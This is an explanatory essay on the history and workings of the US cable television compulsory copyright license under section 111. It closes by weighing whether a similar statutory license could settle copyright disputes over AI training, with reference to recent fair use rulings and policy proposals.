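# Cable television's compulsory license as a model for licensing AI training by statute

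## How cable television came to have a copyright license set by law

A statutory license is permission, granted by law, to use copyrighted works without the owner's consent in return for a set royalty. Lawyers also call it a compulsory license because the owner cannot refuse. American cable systems have used one since 1978 to carry the programs that television stations broadcast, and some copyright scholars and lawyers now think a similar license could settle the dispute over training artificial intelligence on copyrighted works. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office asked the public whether Congress should consider such a license for AI training. *Copyright Office Seeks Comments on Compulsory Copyright License for Generative AI* (2024), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, traces the history of compulsory licenses back to player pianos.

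United States copyright law gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, including the rights to copy it (the reproduction right), perform it in public (the public performance right) and display it in public, or to authorize others to do so. An unlicensed user can argue that none of these rights covers its use, in which case the use does not infringe, even if it is profitable. The user can also argue fair use, a doctrine in section 107 of the Copyright Act that excuses some unlicensed uses after a court weighs four factors, including the effect on the work's market.

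Cable operators won on the first argument. AI companies rely mainly on the second, because training plainly involves copying. Developers download or scan works, store them in datasets, and copy the data again into a computer's memory as the model processes it. Whether the finished model also contains copies of some of those works is disputed.

### Piano rolls

Congress wrote its first statutory license in 1909, a year after a music publisher lost *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* in the U.S. Supreme Court. The publisher, which owned two songs, had sued a company that sold player pianos and the perforated paper rolls that worked them. The trade was already large, with American firms making between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls in 1902.

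Justice William Day, writing for the Court, held that a copy had to be a "written or printed record" of the music in notation a person could read. Even the people who made piano rolls could not read them as music, so he treated a roll as part of a machine. Lower courts had ruled the same way for years, he added, and Congress had amended the statute during that time without correcting them. Day conceded that manufacturers might be using music without paying for it, but he considered that a matter for the legislature. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes concurred reluctantly. He wrote that, on principle, anything that mechanically reproduces a composer's arrangement of sounds ought to count as a copy, and that if the statute was too narrow to cover this, it ought to be widened by a further act.

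The 1909 Copyright Act gave composers a right over mechanical reproductions of their music but limited that right in the same provision. A copyright owner could still keep a song off piano rolls entirely. But once the owner had used the song on a roll, or let anyone else do so, any other manufacturer could make rolls of it for a royalty of two cents each. That license survives, much amended, as section 115 of the current Act. According to Arnold & Porter, copyright owners gain recognition in this exchange that the new technology affects their rights and that they must be paid, while the technology's owners gain access without having to negotiate for each work.

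### Fortnightly

Cable television began in the 1950s as a way to improve poor reception. People in small towns behind hills or far from a transmitter paid an entrepreneur to build one good antenna and run wires from it to their homes. Copyright owners took little notice at first because the systems were too small to affect them, according to *The Cable and Satellite Carrier Compulsory Licenses* (1992), a history and critique that the head of the U.S. Copyright Office prepared for two senators.

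Fortnightly Corporation ran two such systems, in Clarksburg and Fairmont, West Virginia. Its hilltop antennas picked up five stations in Pittsburgh, Steubenville and Wheeling, between 52 and 82 miles away, and subscribers paid a flat $3.75 to $5 a month. About 7,900 of the 11,442 occupied homes in the Clarksburg area had signed up by 1960. United Artists Television owned films that the five stations had licenses to broadcast. None of those licenses authorized cable carriage, and several forbade it. United Artists sued for infringement of its public performance right and won in the trial court and on appeal.

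In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to one, with three justices taking no part, that a cable company did not perform the films it carried. The appeals court had ruled against the company after asking how much it did to bring about the viewing of the films. Justice Potter Stewart objected that this test would also cover a landlord who put up a shared antenna for his tenants, and every manufacturer of television sets. He asked instead what function cable served. Broadcasters select and procure programs and send them to the public, while viewers supply the equipment that turns the signal back into pictures and sound. Earlier courts had treated broadcasters as exhibitors and viewers as an audience, which Stewart summarized as "Broadcasters perform. Viewers do not perform." He grouped cable with the viewers because it carried whatever it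 received, unedited. A man who built an antenna on a hill and ran a cable to his own house would not be performing, nor would neighbors who built one together, and Fortnightly differed only in being a business. The Court did not rely on fair use because, on this view, there was no infringement to excuse.

Justice Abe Fortas dissented. He wrote that applying a 1909 statute to cable was "like trying to repair a television set with a mallet," so he wanted the Court to disturb as little as it could until Congress acted. In *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle Realty Co.* (1931), the justices had unanimously held that a hotel performed music when it received a radio broadcast on a master set and piped it to the guest rooms. Fortas could not see how a cable system differed, but the majority confined that precedent to its facts. He also thought the functional test was too broad, because a television camera at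 a play does the same job as a spectator's eye. In a distinction that would matter later, he said a cable system may be little more than a cooperative antenna within the area a station normally covers, but does something no viewer's antenna could do once it carries the signal beyond that area.

The Solicitor General, who argues the federal government's cases, had proposed a similar line to the Court. He first asked the justices to wait and let Congress finish its work. When they went ahead, he proposed that they find cable systems to be performing the programs but imply a license, as a matter of law, wherever a system operated inside the station's "Grade B contour," roughly the outer limit of acceptable reception. Stewart declined, writing, "That job is for Congress." Fortas, who dissented, also thought the Court could not adopt the proposal. Eight years later Congress drew a similar line,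 charging cable systems for distant signals (stations from outside the local area) and next to nothing for local ones.

### Bargaining under a freeze

Congress was not ready to legislate on cable right away. The House Judiciary Committee had already written a cable provision into its general copyright revision bill. The provision exempted some retransmissions and imposed full liability on others. For a middle group, liability depended on whether the cable system had notice that a local station held exclusive rights to the program. In April 1967 the House struck the provision after members objected that another committee was responsible for communications policy, and it sent the rest of the bill to the Senate.

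The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, was the body that constrained cable in these years. In 1959 it had found no basis for regulating cable. By 1966 it saw cable as a threat to local stations, and it began to require a full hearing before a system in a major market could import a distant signal. The backlog of requests amounted to a freeze. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority one week before it decided *Fortnightly*. So in the summer of 1968 a cable operator owed United Artists nothing for the films it relayed, but it could not add the distant stations it wanted to sell in most of the places worth expanding into.

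The FCC would have preferred that copyright law force cable systems to bargain for the broadcasts they imported. Since the law did not, the FCC proposed at the end of 1968 that cable systems obtain each distant station's consent, and it allowed some experiments while it considered the rule. Broadcasters refused in almost every case, and the U.S. Copyright Office judged that the experiments had shown the idea to be unworkable. The experiments are weaker evidence against voluntary licensing than that judgment suggests, because the refusals came from stations, which competed with cable for viewers, and not from the studios and sports leagues that owned the programs.

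The cable and broadcasting industries also tried to reach a private settlement. In May 1969 lawyers for the National Cable Television Association and the National Association of Broadcasters drafted a plan under which cable would pay for all its retransmissions and receive a statutory license for local signals and for enough distant ones to give each market adequate service. The cable association's board accepted the plan, but the broadcasters' board did not. Later that year a Senate subcommittee used much of the plan in the first copyright revision bill to contain a statutory license for cable, with fees set as a percentage of what subscribers paid. Broadcasters and copyright owners thought the bill favored cable, and it died at the end of that Congress. In 1970 the FCC proposed a scheme, never adopted, in which cable systems would import four distant stations, replace their commercials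 with ones from local broadcasters, and give five percent of subscription revenue to public broadcasting.

Pressure from the White House broke the deadlock. Clay Whitehead, who directed its Office of Telecommunications Policy, worked with the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, and on November 2, 1971 put a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the three industries. The FCC would let cable import a fixed quota of distant signals, local stations would get some exclusivity for the programs they had bought, and everyone would support separate legislation creating a statutory license. Nobody liked the proposal much, but cable's representatives accepted it because they feared that failure would bring congressional hearings and leave the freeze in place indefinitely.

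The FCC put its half of this "consensus agreement" into force in 1972, before Congress had delivered the other half. A cable system in one of the fifty largest markets could import enough stations to offer three network affiliates and three independents. Systems in the next fifty markets could offer three and two, and those in smaller markets three and one. Systems in the top hundred markets could also add two more signals, and existing systems could keep the signals they already carried. In the largest markets, a cable operator had to black out an imported program if a local station held exclusive rights to it, which removed much of what the quotas allowed.

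### Teleprompter

CBS and other program producers had sued the Teleprompter Corporation in 1964 over five cable systems, but had agreed to wait for the decision in *Fortnightly*. After that decision, they argued that cable had changed because it now made its own programs, sold advertising, and brought in stations from hundreds of miles away. The appeals court accepted the last point. It held that a cable system performed a viewer's function when it relayed a signal that a local antenna could pick up, but a broadcaster's function when it imported a signal from beyond the reach of any local antenna.

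In *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that division. Stewart, writing again, found that cable systems' own programs and advertisements had no connection with the broadcasts they relayed. He also found that distance made no difference, because a station that broadcasts a program has released it to the public, and receiving it remains a viewer's act however long the cable is. The producers pointed out that operators chose which stations to import, and that the operator in Farmington, New Mexico, had picked one in Los Angeles over 113 others that were as near or nearer. Stewart answered that an operator made this choice once and then carried everything the station sent.

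The producers' better argument was that cable reduced the value of their reruns. An owner seldom recovers the cost of a program from its first broadcast and counts on selling reruns to other stations, market by market. When a cable system brings in the same episodes from Los Angeles, the rerun rights in Farmington are worth less. Stewart answered that advertisers, not viewers, pay for broadcast television, and that they pay according to audience size, so a station whose signal traveled further would have a larger audience to sell. The appeals court had thought this contrary to common sense, since a Los Angeles car dealer gains nothing from being seen in New Mexico, and nobody had produced evidence that local advertisers would pay more. Stewart did not really contest this. He wrote in a footnote that proof of a loss would have "very little relevance" when the only question was whether cable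 performed the programs. A court weighing fair use could not have set market harm aside so easily.

Justice Harry Blackmun, who had joined the Court since 1968, said he would have sided with Fortas then. Because *Fortnightly* was now precedent, he would have limited it to its facts and affirmed the appeals court. Justice William Douglas, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissented more angrily. Teleprompter's signal reached Farmington over a 1,300-mile chain of relays, and Douglas wrote that if function was the test, the company was a broadcaster and its conduct was piracy. He also quoted a report that a Cabinet committee under Whitehead had sent to the President seven weeks earlier. The committee wanted most businesses that sold programs over cable channels to negotiate licenses in the ordinary way, but it recommended a blanket license by statute for the cable operator's own retransmissions,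 because existing regulation had led operators to expect one.

### The 1976 Act

After *Teleprompter*, copyright owners could be paid for retransmission only if Congress acted, and the copyright revision bill began to advance. The Senate passed a version in September 1974. More than a hundred witnesses testified before a House subcommittee the next year, and the cable section was still unsettled when the Senate voted again in February 1976. In April the cable association and the Motion Picture Association of America agreed on a royalty formula, which allowed the bill to proceed. President Ford signed the Act on October 19, 1976, and it took effect at the start of 1978.

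The cable industry agreed to pay even though it had won twice in the Supreme Court. Those victories covered only copyright, and the FCC still decided which signals cable could carry. The 1971 agreement had tied the easing of those limits to support for a copyright bill, and a revised statute was likely to make cable systems liable whether or not it included a license. The proposed fees were also modest, set by a House bill of 1975 at between 0.5 and 2.5 percent of a system's receipts from subscribers.

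The new Act made cable retransmission subject to copyright and licensed it at the same time, as the 1909 Act had done for piano rolls. A cable system that retransmitted a broadcast now publicly performed the programs in it, and so infringed unless it had permission. Section 111 gave that permission to any system that filed its accounts, paid the royalty and followed the FCC's rules on carriage. A system that altered the programs, or carried a signal the FCC did not allow, could be sued for infringement in the ordinary way. Section 111 also exempts some relays from both liability and payment, including a hotel's relay of broadcast signals to its guests' rooms, which was roughly the conduct that the Court had condemned in 1931.

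*Copyright Law Revision* (1976), the House Judiciary Committee report that accompanied the bill, gives the reason for choosing a license over a plain exclusive right. The committee reasoned that cable systems were businesses built on other people's programs and should pay for them, but that it would be impractical to make every system negotiate with every owner whose work it carried. A station's schedule contains programs with many different owners, and the cable operator relays all of it at the moment of broadcast, with no control over what comes next. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, had acknowledged the problem as early as 1965, when he opposed any exemption for commercial cable systems and told owners to offer practical suggestions for clearing rights in advance.

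Congress also adopted the view of the market that Stewart had dismissed. It reasoned that carrying a local station cost copyright owners nothing, because people nearby could already watch it free, but that carrying a distant one did cost them something. The distant station's local advertisers would not pay extra for viewers who would never visit their shops, so the station had no more to spend on programs. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, that is why the royalty falls almost entirely on distant signals.

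### Aereo

The Supreme Court did not say how far the 1976 Act had displaced its two cable rulings until *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas and assigned one to a subscriber each time they chose a program, so each viewer's stream came from a separate antenna and a separate recording. The design fitted *Fortnightly* very well. Aereo argued that it only rented out equipment and that its customers did the rest.

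Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for a majority of six, held that Congress had amended the Act in 1976 in large part to reject *Fortnightly* and *Teleprompter*. Under the new definitions, broadcasters and viewers both perform, and so does a cable system that retransmits a broadcast, in the statute's words, "by means of any device or process." The majority found Aereo similar enough to a cable system that the technical differences did not change the result. Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, replied that the subscriber, not Aereo, selected the program, and that if the company had found a loophole, Congress should be the one to close it.

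Aereo then sought the compulsory license, arguing that if it was enough like a cable system to infringe copyright, it should be able to pay for the license as cable systems do. The Copyright Office took the position that section 111 did not cover retransmission over the internet, and a federal court in New York agreed in October 2014. Aereo filed for bankruptcy the next month. Congress had written the public performance right broadly enough to cover future technologies but had limited the license to cable systems.

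## How the cable license collects and divides money, and how it has performed

A cable system that meets the conditions in section 111 automatically holds the license that Aereo wanted. The license covers every program on every American station the system relays, as well as Mexican and Canadian stations. However, most systems that are both more than 150 miles from the Canadian border and south of the forty-second parallel cannot use it for Canadian stations.

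### Accounts and deposits

Twice a year, the operator sends the Copyright Office a statement of account. Under the U.S. Code, the statement lists the stations the system relayed, the number of subscribers, and the system's gross receipts, meaning what subscribers paid for the basic service that includes broadcast stations. Apart from a log of certain substituted programs, the operator does not have to identify programs or their owners. For the first half of 2026, operators had to file between July 1 and August 29 and pay a filing fee of $15, $20 or $725, depending on system size, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Licensing Connection* (2026).

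The Office deducts its costs and deposits the rest with the Treasury, which invests it in interest-bearing government securities until the owners receive it. Owners can check an operator's figures only through one independent auditor acting for all of them, and within three years of the end of the year in which the operator filed.

### The fee

Small systems pay little, and they owe the same however many distant stations they carry. A system with half-yearly receipts of $263,800 or less pays 0.5 percent of a reduced receipts figure, so one that took in $200,000 owes $681. A system with receipts between $263,800 and $527,600 pays 0.5 percent on the first $263,800 and 1 percent on the rest, which comes to less than $4,000. Systems with receipts above $527,600 supplied more than 90 percent of the royalties for 2014 through 2017, according to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of Cable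 Royalty Funds*.

A large system's fee depends on its distant signal equivalents, a count of distant stations weighted by type. An independent station counts as one, and a network affiliate or public station as a quarter. An affiliate counts for less because the royalty covers only its non-network programs. The system pays 1.064 percent of gross receipts for the first equivalent, 0.701 percent for each of the next three, and 0.330 percent for each one after that.

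For example, a large system with gross receipts of $10 million for the half-year might carry two distant independent stations and one distant network affiliate, which together count as 2.25 equivalents.

| Part of the fee | Share of gross receipts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First independent station | 1.064% | $106,400 |
| Second independent station | 0.701% | $70,100 |
| Network affiliate | 0.25 × 0.701% = 0.17525% | $17,525 |
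| Total | 1.94025% | $194,025 |

Every large system owes a minimum of 1.064 percent, even if it carries no distant stations. The fee in the table already includes this minimum. If this system dropped all three distant stations, it would still owe $106,400. It could then carry one of the independents again without owing more, which later made it hard to infer from the fees how much operators valued the programs.

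In the example, every subscriber receives all three stations. Since 2010, a system that delivers a distant station to only some communities has calculated that station's fee from the payments of subscribers in those communities alone, but it still owes at least the minimum fee, which is based on all subscribers' payments.

It also assumes that the FCC's old quotas would have allowed all three stations. The FCC repealed its quotas and its blackout rules for syndicated programs in 1980, and the body that then set the rates added two charges in 1982 to make up the owners' losses. Under the first, an operator pays 3.75 percent instead of the ordinary rate for a distant signal that the quotas would have kept out. If the second independent were such a station, it would cost $375,000 instead of $70,100, and the total bill would rise to $498,925. The second charge, the syndicated exclusivity surcharge,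 replaced the blackout rules and now rarely applies. The Copyright Office keeps the proceeds of these charges in funds separate from the basic fund, so operators and owners still need to know what the FCC allowed half a century ago.

The Copyright Royalty Board's judges can revisit the rates every five years, but only to reflect inflation, changes in subscriber prices and changes in FCC rules. They cannot move the fee to a market price. In their last adjustment, in 2021, they adopted the parties' agreement for 2020 through 2024. The proceeding for 2025 through 2029 is the Board's *Adjustment of Royalty Rates for Statutory Cable Retransmission License*. In March 2026 the cable industry's main trade group sued the Copyright Office over its rule for counting gross receipts, the revenue on which the fee is based. The group says the rule makes operators report revenue they never receive (Law360,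 *NCTA*, 2026).

### Claims and categories

Only non-network programs on distant stations earn a royalty, and their owners file claims each July for the previous year. The law firm blog CommLawCenter warned television stations that if they missed the July 31, 2026 deadline, they would collect nothing for the distant carriage of their own programs in 2025. The statute exempts claimants from the antitrust laws so that they can agree on shares, file jointly or appoint a common agent. If all claimants agree, the Judges authorize payment.

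When copyright owners do not agree on how to divide the royalties, the Copyright Royalty Judges first allocate the pool among categories of programs and then divide each category's share among its owners. The Copyright Royalty Tribunal did this from the first royalty year, 1978, until Congress abolished it in 1993. Panels of three arbitrators then made recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who made the final decision. Congress replaced the panels with the Judges in 2004.

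The claimants have grouped themselves into eight categories. In August 2026 they proposed provisional shares for an early payment from the 2023 pool, in the Allocation Phase Parties' *Motion for Partial Distribution of 2023 Cable Funds* (2026). The table gives those shares for the basic fund, calculated after National Public Radio receives 0.16 percent for noncommercial radio.

| Category | Programs | Provisional share |
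|---|---|---|
| Program Suppliers | Movies and syndicated series | 24.8% |
| Public Television | Everything on U.S. public stations | 22.3% |
| Commercial Television | Programs that a commercial station makes for itself, mostly news | 17.6% |
| Canadian Claimants | Most programs on Canadian stations | 14.5% |
| Joint Sports Claimants | Live professional and college team sports | 11.1% |
| Devotional Claimants | Syndicated religious programs | 6.3% |
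| Music Claimants | Music in all the programs | 3.5% |

### What a category is worth

Congress gave the Judges no standard for dividing the royalties. They and their predecessors settled on "relative marketplace value," the proportions in which operators would have paid owners for the programs in a free market. Because the statutory license replaced that market, the Judges have to imagine it. They decide only how to split a fixed sum, not whether that sum is close to what the programs would have sold for.

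One way to estimate the proportions is the Bortz survey, named after the firm that conducts it. Cable executives say how they would divide a fixed budget among the types of programs on the distant stations they carried. The other main way is a regression, in which economists compare the fees each large system paid with the minutes of each type of program on its distant stations. They estimate how much the fee rises with an extra minute of sports, news or religion, holding the rest constant, and multiply by the number of minutes to get each category's share.

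An executive answering a survey spends no money, whereas a regression uses what operators actually did. But the law sets the price of a distant station by its type, whatever programs it shows, so the regression works only if operators choose stations for their programs and pay more when they add one. Commercial Television Claimants (2026), the broadcasters' group, argued in a brief on the 2018 to 2021 royalties that many operators do neither. Some carry a station because the law requires it. Others, like the system in the example, owe the minimum fee anyway and can add a station without paying more. The second problem grew after WGN America, a Chicago station that many systems had carried as a distant signal, became an ordinary cable network around the end of 2014.

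The religious broadcasters contend that cable operators' survey answers reflect the separate fees operators pay stations for consent to carry their signals, and they offered a study based on interviews as evidence. The commercial broadcasters call that study deeply flawed.

Claimants change their positions on these questions. The sports leagues relied partly on a regression for the 2010 to 2013 royalties, then opposed every regression for 2014 to 2017. The commercial broadcasters' economist used one for 2014 but rejected the method for the next three years, citing changes in the industry. The decision makers have also changed their approach. From 2004 they relied mainly on surveys, with regressions in support, but for 2010 to 2013 the Judges started from a regression, according to the appeals court opinion on FindLaw. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews the Judges' decisions,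 upheld that allocation in 2020.

### The 2014 to 2017 money

To divide the royalties for 2014 to 2017, the Judges held a month of hearings in spring 2023, with 33 live witnesses and more than 400 exhibits. They ruled on requests for rehearing in March 2024. The sports leagues and public television then appealed, and on September 22, 2026, the D.C. Circuit threw out the allocation in *Office of the Commissioner of Baseball v. Librarian of Congress* and told the Judges to explain it better.

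Public television lost its part of the appeal. It had objected to a test that excluded cable systems that paid only the minimum fee from the regression, arguing that distant stations still had value to those systems. According to IP Update's *Copyright Royalty Board royalty rate allocations must be explained*, the court found the exclusion reasonable because a regression that measures willingness to pay for one more signal cannot capture the preferences of an operator who pays nothing extra for it. The court also accepted that market changes justified a new method, and it rejected public television's objection to leaving out stations that operators had to carry.

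The sports leagues had attacked the Copyright Royalty Judges' reliance on both the regression and the Bortz survey. But the court found fault with the final step, in which the Judges set the categories' shares, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations*. One member of the three-judge panel dissented in part. The Copyright Royalty Judges must now revisit the division of royalties that operators began paying in 2014.

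Even a valid allocation would not have ended the disputes, because owners within a category can also disagree. The Copyright Royalty Board's docket shows that in October 2026 two groups of religious claimants were still filing motions to obtain each other's documents over the same four years. In an earlier dispute, over royalties for 2000 to 2003, twenty-three ministries opposed a company that represents smaller owners. The case reached the D.C. Circuit (2015) more than a decade after the programs aired. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Settling Devotional Claimants v. CRB* (2015), the ministries complained that the Judges had rejected both sides' valuation methods and then split the difference. The court sent the division back to the Judges.

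### Later years and early payments

The proceeding for 2018 to 2021 is also unfinished. According to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Order 10 Regarding Further Proceedings*, the Judges said in January 2026 that they intended to decide it on written submissions, but the briefs filed that summer cite live testimony. The Board's docket lists the case as open, with the last filings dated August 14, 2026.

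The 2023 royalty pool held $214.3 million in September 2025. In August 2026 the Judges opened the proceeding to divide it and invited objections to the claimants' request for an early payment of 40 percent, or $85.7 million. Objections were due September 16, according to PRIA's *Cable TV Royalties* (2026), a summary of the official notice. On September 22 the D.C. Circuit threw out the 2014 to 2017 allocation, which the claimants had used to calculate their provisional shares.

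Early payments reduce the harm from these delays. The Judges can release part of a pool if no claimant reasonably objects and the recipients promise to return any excess. They released 60 percent of the 2014 royalties in August 2016, so the claimant groups have had most of that money for a decade. But the proportion released early has fallen. The government released 80 percent of the 1992 and 1993 pools in 1994, and the Judges released between 50 and 60 percent for each year from 2010 to 2016. For later years they have released 40 percent, and they did not make the 2022 payment until August 2025. Small owners depend on the claimant groups to pass on their share.

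Claimants who promised to return any excess can also face a demand for it many years later. On July 24, 2026, the Copyright Office's licensing section wrote to several claimant groups, giving them twelve days to repay, with interest, alleged overpayments from the 2004 to 2009 cable pools and from satellite pools going back to 1999. The Joint Sports Claimants denied being overpaid and asked the Judges to suspend the demand. Public television, which the letter did not name, joined a similar motion by a group of Interested Parties because it had received satellite money "a quarter of a century ago."

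### Retransmission consent

In 1992, Congress created a second payment for broadcast carriage. Every three years, a commercial station chooses between requiring local cable systems to carry it for free and negotiating a price for its consent. Cable, satellite and online television services now pay stations more than $10 billion a year for consent, over forty times the 2023 royalty pool.

Retransmission consent fees and section 111 royalties pay for different rights, so the difference between them does not show that section 111 underpays program owners by a factor of forty. Stations collect consent fees for the use of their signals, while program owners collect section 111 royalties for the copyright in their programs. Most consent fees are for local stations, which account for almost none of the copyright royalty. A station can also threaten to withdraw its signal in the middle of the football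 season, while a program owner cannot refuse retransmission under section 111.

The consent fees are nevertheless some evidence that operators will pay a great deal for broadcast channels when the seller can refuse. Commercial broadcasters cite the fees to the Judges as proof that operators value their programs. The fees are weaker evidence that the license is unnecessary, because a station negotiates for one signal and the operator still relies on section 111 to clear the copyrights in everything on it.

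### Internet services

The statute defines a cable system as a facility that relays broadcasts to paying subscribers by "wires, cables, microwave, or other communications channels." In 2010 a Seattle company called ivi began streaming broadcast stations over the internet to subscribers anywhere in the country for about $5 a month. It argued that the internet was one of those other channels, so it could use the license. It also said it was not a cable system under communications law, and so owed the stations no consent fees.

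In *WPIX v. ivi* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld an order that shut the service down. The judges found the definition unclear, so they looked to its purpose. They concluded that Congress had wanted to help local systems reach people with poor reception, not to license a nationwide service. To cover satellite carriers, Congress had written a separate license in 1988. The court also deferred to the Copyright Office's longstanding view that internet services did not qualify. In *Fox Television Stations v. Aereokiller* (2017), the Ninth Circuit also found section 111 ambiguous and accepted the Office's view.

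Cable operators thus kept a license that their newer streaming competitors could not get. The courts had reason to be cautious, because streaming a local station nationwide could destroy the value of selling its programs market by market. But they reached this result by deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule requiring such deference, but it left earlier decisions like these in force.

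### Advice to repeal

The Copyright Office, which administers the license, has twice advised Congress to move toward ending it. The Office began reviewing the cable and satellite licenses in 2007, and in 2008 it recommended abolishing both for distant signals because it judged that these industries were no longer young and could negotiate. Congress instead passed a law in 2010 that renewed the satellite license, changed the cable formula and gave copyright owners the right to audit. The law also ordered the Copyright Office to report on how a phase-out might work, and the Office of the Commissioner of Baseball (2011) filed comments in that inquiry.

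The Office's 2011 report recommended that Congress set a date for ending the distant-signal licenses and suggested private replacements. Stations could acquire the right to sublicense the programs they broadcast, copyright owners could license collectively, or operators could negotiate with owners directly. Congress again kept section 111. In 2019 it limited the satellite license to a few groups of customers, such as truckers and owners of recreational vehicles. Congress had needed to renew the satellite license every few years, but section 111 has no expiry date, so its supporters have never needed to win a vote to keep it.

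One advantage of the license is that an operator can add a distant station by listing it on a form, without tracing the owners of its programs. Tracing them would involve many programs. An economist for the commercial broadcasters counted at least 1,323 distinct programs about COVID-19 alone on the distant stations that cable systems carried between 2018 and 2021. Some owners also settle quickly enough to avoid the worst delays. The music societies, which already collect for most songwriters, and National Public Radio agreed in 2022 on their shares of the 2014 to 2017 royalties and left the proceeding before the hearings began.

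The parties still have to bargain over value, but the license moved most of the bargaining to after the broadcast, when a disagreement delays payment to the copyright owners but does not interrupt the program. By contrast, when a station and a cable operator cannot agree on retransmission consent, subscribers can lose the channel.

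## Whether AI training calls for the same bargain

Cable operators had won twice in the Supreme Court before Congress made them pay. AI developers have won two rulings from trial judges in California, and an appeals court has ruled against the maker of a different kind of AI tool. The Supreme Court has not decided a case about AI training.

### The fair use rulings

The two California rulings came in June 2025, and both concerned books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's language models on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He did not excuse the pirated copies the company had also collected, and it later settled with the authors. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta and did not treat the unlawful source of its books as decisive.

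According to Bruni's *Training on Trial*, a comparison of the two rulings, the judges also disagreed about market dilution, the theory that a model's output can hurt authors without resembling any particular book, as when thousands of AI-written romance novels crowd out human-written ones. Alsup found the theory too speculative. Chhabria thought it might defeat fair use in a later case, but the authors suing Meta had not produced the evidence. Neither judge counted as harm the license fees that authors lost because the developer had not paid for training. An owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use, so counting it automatically would tilt every case toward the owner.

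On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, and it decided for the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, had trained a legal search tool on Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the holding that copyright protects the headnotes.

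The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" and stressed that it did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Before the argument in June, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had set out how the case differed from those over generative AI. Ross's tool was not generative and competed directly with Westlaw, and the headnotes involved relatively little creativity. Madigan (2026), a lawyer for copyright owners, expects the reasoning to apply more widely in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The ruling does not bind the courts in California or New York, where the largest suits are.

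One of those is the combined litigation by authors and news publishers against OpenAI, before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The Justice Department is not a party, but on September 1, 2026 it filed a statement urging him to find that training is fair use. Sag (2026) summarizes the filing in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* and agrees with most of it. The Department argued that training is highly transformative, meaning that it uses the works for a very different purpose, and that the court should judge it separately from anything the model later produces. It rejected the market dilution argument because copyright does not protect authors from competition as such. Albanese (2026) reported in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the Department also told the judge that requiring "paid licensing" would disadvantage American AI companies.

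Stein is free to ignore the statement. His case was heading toward summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial, and was still pending in November. Bruni counted nearly a hundred active American copyright suits over generative AI at the end of March 2026.

In 1968 the Solicitor General asked the Supreme Court to hold cable systems liable for distant signals, and in 1971 the White House pushed the industries toward a statutory license. In 2026, by contrast, the Justice Department argued against any broad duty to license works for AI training.

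### What each side would be trading

In *Fortnightly* and *Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court held that relaying broadcasts fell outside copyright owners' rights. Any cable operator could therefore relay them without infringing, even if the owners could prove lost sales. AI developers are in a weaker legal position because they copy whole works, which infringes the reproduction right unless it is fair use.

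In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its study of AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. The Office concluded that whether training is fair use depends on which works a developer uses, where it gets them, for what purpose, and with what controls on the output. It found that use for analysis or research was likely to be fair, but that commercial use of "vast troves" of works to produce competing material went beyond the established limits of fair use, especially when the works came from illegal sources.

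A statutory license for AI training would therefore be a different bargain from the cable license of 1976. Program owners then had no right over retransmission, and Congress gave them one along with a royalty. The Copyright Office describes statutory licenses as legislative compromises that have historically accompanied an expansion of owners' rights. Authors already have the reproduction right. They would give up the power to refuse permission and the chance of winning damages, in return for a payment that a fair use ruling might deny them. Developers would gain legal certainty by paying for something they may be entitled to do for free. This is closer to settling a lawsuit than to the cable bargain, and its appeal to each side depends on how that side expects the lawsuits over training to end.

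Private licensing can also affect the lawsuits. Courts weighing market harm consider licensing markets that already exist or are likely to develop, so each deal an owner signs may weaken the next developer's defense. At a Berkeley symposium in April 2026, Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory, said the editor of *The Atlantic* had described signing one AI license to prove that such a market existed. Copyright owners could not use this tactic against cable systems, because licensing the systems would not have made their retransmissions performances under copyright law.

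### Proposals for a statutory license

Few scholars who discuss a statutory license for AI training use cable as the model. Most start with music, where Congress has used such licenses since the days of the piano roll and has revised them several times to cover new technology.

Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt made the general case for statutory licenses at the Berkeley symposium. According to notes by another speaker, Tushnet (2026), in *Panel 6*, he said that a reproduction right is "sterile" when arranging a license costs more than the license is worth. He does not see a statutory license as a concession to users at the owners' expense, because it creates trade that would otherwise be unlikely. Without one, either the technology cannot get the works or the owners go unpaid.

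In Tushnet's account, Gervais did not propose a compulsory license for AI training. He pointed to voluntary licenses, which were already spreading among valuable sources. He also warned against a levy. Congress had imposed a royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media in 1992, and consumers soon switched to other technology. In his earlier comments to the Copyright Office, Gervais was among those who favored extended collective licenses for particular types of work.

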